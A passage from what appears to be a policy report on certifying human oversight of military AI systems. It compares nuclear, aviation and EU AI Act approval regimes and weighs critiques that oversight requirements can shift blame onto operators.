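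The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. These officers have an obvious interest in a larger staff. Former officials interviewed by Defense One were less alarmed, and thought the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. But a certificate of supervision is a second opinion, so even the milder view should worry a buyer who wants the Director to sign one.

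Programmes in the department's rapid pathway get even less attention. As of February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 were on the Director's list, according to the letter from Warren and Representative Donald Norcross. Some of the Director's staff fear that the services will choose this pathway to avoid operational testing.

Congress has since required the department to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties. In June 2026 the office was still analysing its workload and staffing. By the end of July it had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported at the end of August that lawmakers were demanding an explanation. The public had learned from one of those reports that IVAS made soldiers ill. If the reports stay offline, outsiders will find it much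 harder to learn that a supervision test ended in failure.

### How the US approves nuclear control rooms

Civilian regulators have dealt with a similar problem. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which operators misread what was happening inside a reactor, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to examine control rooms much more closely. Its staff now use NUREG-0711, a guide last revised in 2012, to review the human-factors work behind a new design. The guide's 12 elements include task analysis, staffing, procedures, training and in-service monitoring.

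The most relevant part for a defence buyer is "integrated system validation". The company seeking approval builds a full simulator of the control room and has operating crews work through a sample of normal operations, equipment failures and accidents. The sample should include failed instruments, high workload and conditions that tend to provoke mistakes, with fatigue as one factor to consider. The company has to decide beforehand which measures determine a pass and which only help explain the results. When crews fail, it has to find out why, correct the problem and show that the correction works.

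Under the guide, participants should resemble the people who will run the plant, so licensed operators are suitable but trainers and engineers are not. Members of the design organisation and people who took part in earlier evaluations can't participate. The company also shouldn't pick crews because they are especially good, as the Army did when it tested the Stinger.

NuScale, which designs small reactors, used simulator trials to support its plan for six licensed operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room, and the NRC accepted the plan. The plan resembles the claim that half as many analysts can handle the same number of flags, except that NuScale had to test its plan with crews first.

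The company runs the validation, NRC staff review the methods and results, and the NRC decides whether to approve the design. The NRC licenses each operator separately, after written and simulator exams, and operators have to keep requalifying. A defence buyer should likewise approve a design separately from qualifying the people who operate it. NUREG-0711 is guidance that sets no general catch rate, and a company may propose another method. The NRC's main advantage is that a plant can't operate without its permission.

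### How aviation regulators deal with crew error

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has regulated crew error in large aircraft since 2013 under section 25.1302 of its airworthiness standards. Europe's regulator adopted a similar rule earlier. Under the FAA rule, controls and displays must give pilots what they need in a clear form and make them aware of the effects of their actions. The equipment must behave predictably, let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task and, as far as practicable, help them manage errors reasonably expected in service. The rule doesn't cover poor manual flying or deliberate harm.

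Manufacturers can use design descriptions, comparisons with approved equipment, analysis, simulator trials or flight tests to show compliance. The FAA expects more evidence for features that are new or complex. The agency signs the type certificate, which approves the design, but lets authorised employees of the manufacturer make many of the detailed findings.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the main reason not to copy this system in full. In 2017 the FAA approved the MAX with software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down if a single sensor was faulty. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted activation within seconds. It tested their response in a simulator, but the National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests hadn't reproduced the sensor failure or the other alerts it would set off. Two MAX crashes killed 346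 people. Congress tightened the rules on delegated approvals in 2020.

An established regulator had in effect accepted pilots as the safeguard without seeing a realistic test of whether they could do the job. A certificate for the classifier could have the same flaw if testers showed analysts false labels one at a time in a quiet room.

### Why stable designs are easier to certify

A control room may keep much the same layout for decades, and an aircraft type for longer. A company can justify months of trials with full crews because the result will last for years. Engineers can build a simulator that matches the real thing, and operators can practise on it until they know how its instruments fail. When the design does change, the approval required depends on the size of the change. A nuclear plant's owner can make some changes without prior approval after checking them against set criteria,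 but must get the NRC's approval for the others.

The physics of reactors and aircraft is also well understood, so analysts can list the main accidents, estimate how likely they are and choose test scenarios accordingly, though the list is never complete. Nobody has a comparable list for a chatbot that can misstate anything in its source material.

A defence buyer can copy the nuclear rules for choosing participants, setting pass criteria, and separating the company that runs the trials from the authority that signs the certificate, because these rules don't depend on a stable design. The buyer should not rely on one large validation for the life of the system, because a model that changes every month needs an authority that can approve or refuse a new version within weeks. The NRC has never had to work at that speed, and an understaffed test office would find it very difficult.

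### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) is the best-known general law on human oversight of AI. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in managing road traffic. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

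Article 14 requires suppliers to enable the people overseeing a system, as appropriate, to understand what it can and can't do, watch for anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override or ignore it, and stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border agencies. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

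These abilities match the four steps of supervision fairly well, and an assessor could turn them into a useful checklist. But Article 14 sets no catch rate or deadline, and it doesn't require a trial with representative users. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, since a person can know about the bias and still accept a false label. For most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, suppliers assess their own compliance. Biometric systems and products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, can require assessment by an independent body.

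The Act excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover the classifier. If a supplier also sold its model for managing traffic, the civilian version could fall under the Act, and a defence buyer could ask for that version's oversight documents.

Under the original text, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses on the Act's list and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Anyone who plans to rely on Article 14 should check the current consolidated text for the dates in force.

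### Whether a certificate would make things worse

Ben Green, a scholar of government algorithms, would probably object to the whole project. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. He argues that people can't do what most of these policies expect of them, and that the policies cause harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable. An official who would otherwise reject a classifier that mislabels farmers' tankers may approve it once told that an analyst checks every flag. Suppliers and agencies can then blame the analyst when something goes wrong.

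The experiments on supervision support the first half of his argument, since people often miss a third or more of plausible errors. A certificate could worsen the problem he describes in the second half. A sceptic can question a policy's vague promise of human oversight, but a signed statement with a percentage on it looks like proof. The certificate may also make operators less critical, as praise of an adviser's testing seemed to do with the West Point cadets.

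In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up taking the blame for an accident, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Three Mile Island. An indicator light led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, yet many accounts of the accident centre on operator error. The reprimand that an Army board recommended for the Patriot's tactical director in 2003 fits the same pattern.

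A certificate could worsen the crumple zone by making it easier to blame an analyst for the system's failures. Suppose the chatbot produces 100 faulty summaries a month and 20 analysts catch 70 per cent of them, which is good enough to pass. They miss 30 a month, an average of 1.5 each. If one of those misses leads to a disaster, an investigator will find a signed document that appears to show the analyst could have caught it. The same document shows that the department expected 30 misses a month and went ahead, but the people who signed it have reason to prefer the first reading.

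The best reply is that untested oversight has all these faults too, and no way to expose them. Organisations already promise human control in contracts and policies, but no result could prove those promises false. If analysts have to catch 60 per cent of seeded faults and catch only 35, at least the buyer, and perhaps the public, can see that the promise has failed. A supervision test would also supply evidence that people can carry out the oversight an agency proposes, which Green himself wants agencies to produce and submit for public review before they adopt an algorithm.

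I find this reply convincing only under certain conditions.

A failure must have consequences, so fielding or payment must depend on the signature. The pass mark must be based on the number of errors that commanders can accept. If testers base it on how well analysts did last time, whatever oversight already exists will pass.

Failures must also be reported to someone outside the programme. Where secrecy rules out publication, the results could go to the congressional defence committees, along with the number of attempts it took to pass. Otherwise, a supplier could fail three times, pass once and show only the certificate.

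To answer Elish's objection, the certificate should state how many errors the department expects operators to miss, and a named commander should accept that number in writing. A single miss would then not be evidence of negligence. Investigators could still ask whether an analyst had skipped the check, but they would also have to ask why the commander accepted the risk.

Part of Green's objection still holds. A good catch rate doesn't show that the department should use AI for a particular purpose, but officials may be tempted to treat a pass as if it did. Someone other than the testers needs to justify that use separately.

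### A workable division of labour

No single candidate meets these conditions, but several could share the work. For the classifier, human-factors specialists from outside the programme could design the test, and the service's test agency could run it and sign the certificate. The supplier would provide the model and its error records but have no say in the result. The programme office would agree in the contract not to accept or pay for a version without the agency's signature. This would give the agency the power it lacked with the Patriot.

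The test agency would need people who understand machine learning, and it would have to keep up with model updates. A service with few such people should certify fewer systems, starting with those whose errors do the most harm.

If the classifier's flags could lead directly to a strike, the Director should also review the test before fielding. That would probably require a new law, because the current one focuses on major programmes and full production. It would also require more staff than the office had in January 2026. Until then, a buyer could ask the Director to send observers, which the law already allows for any operational test in the department.
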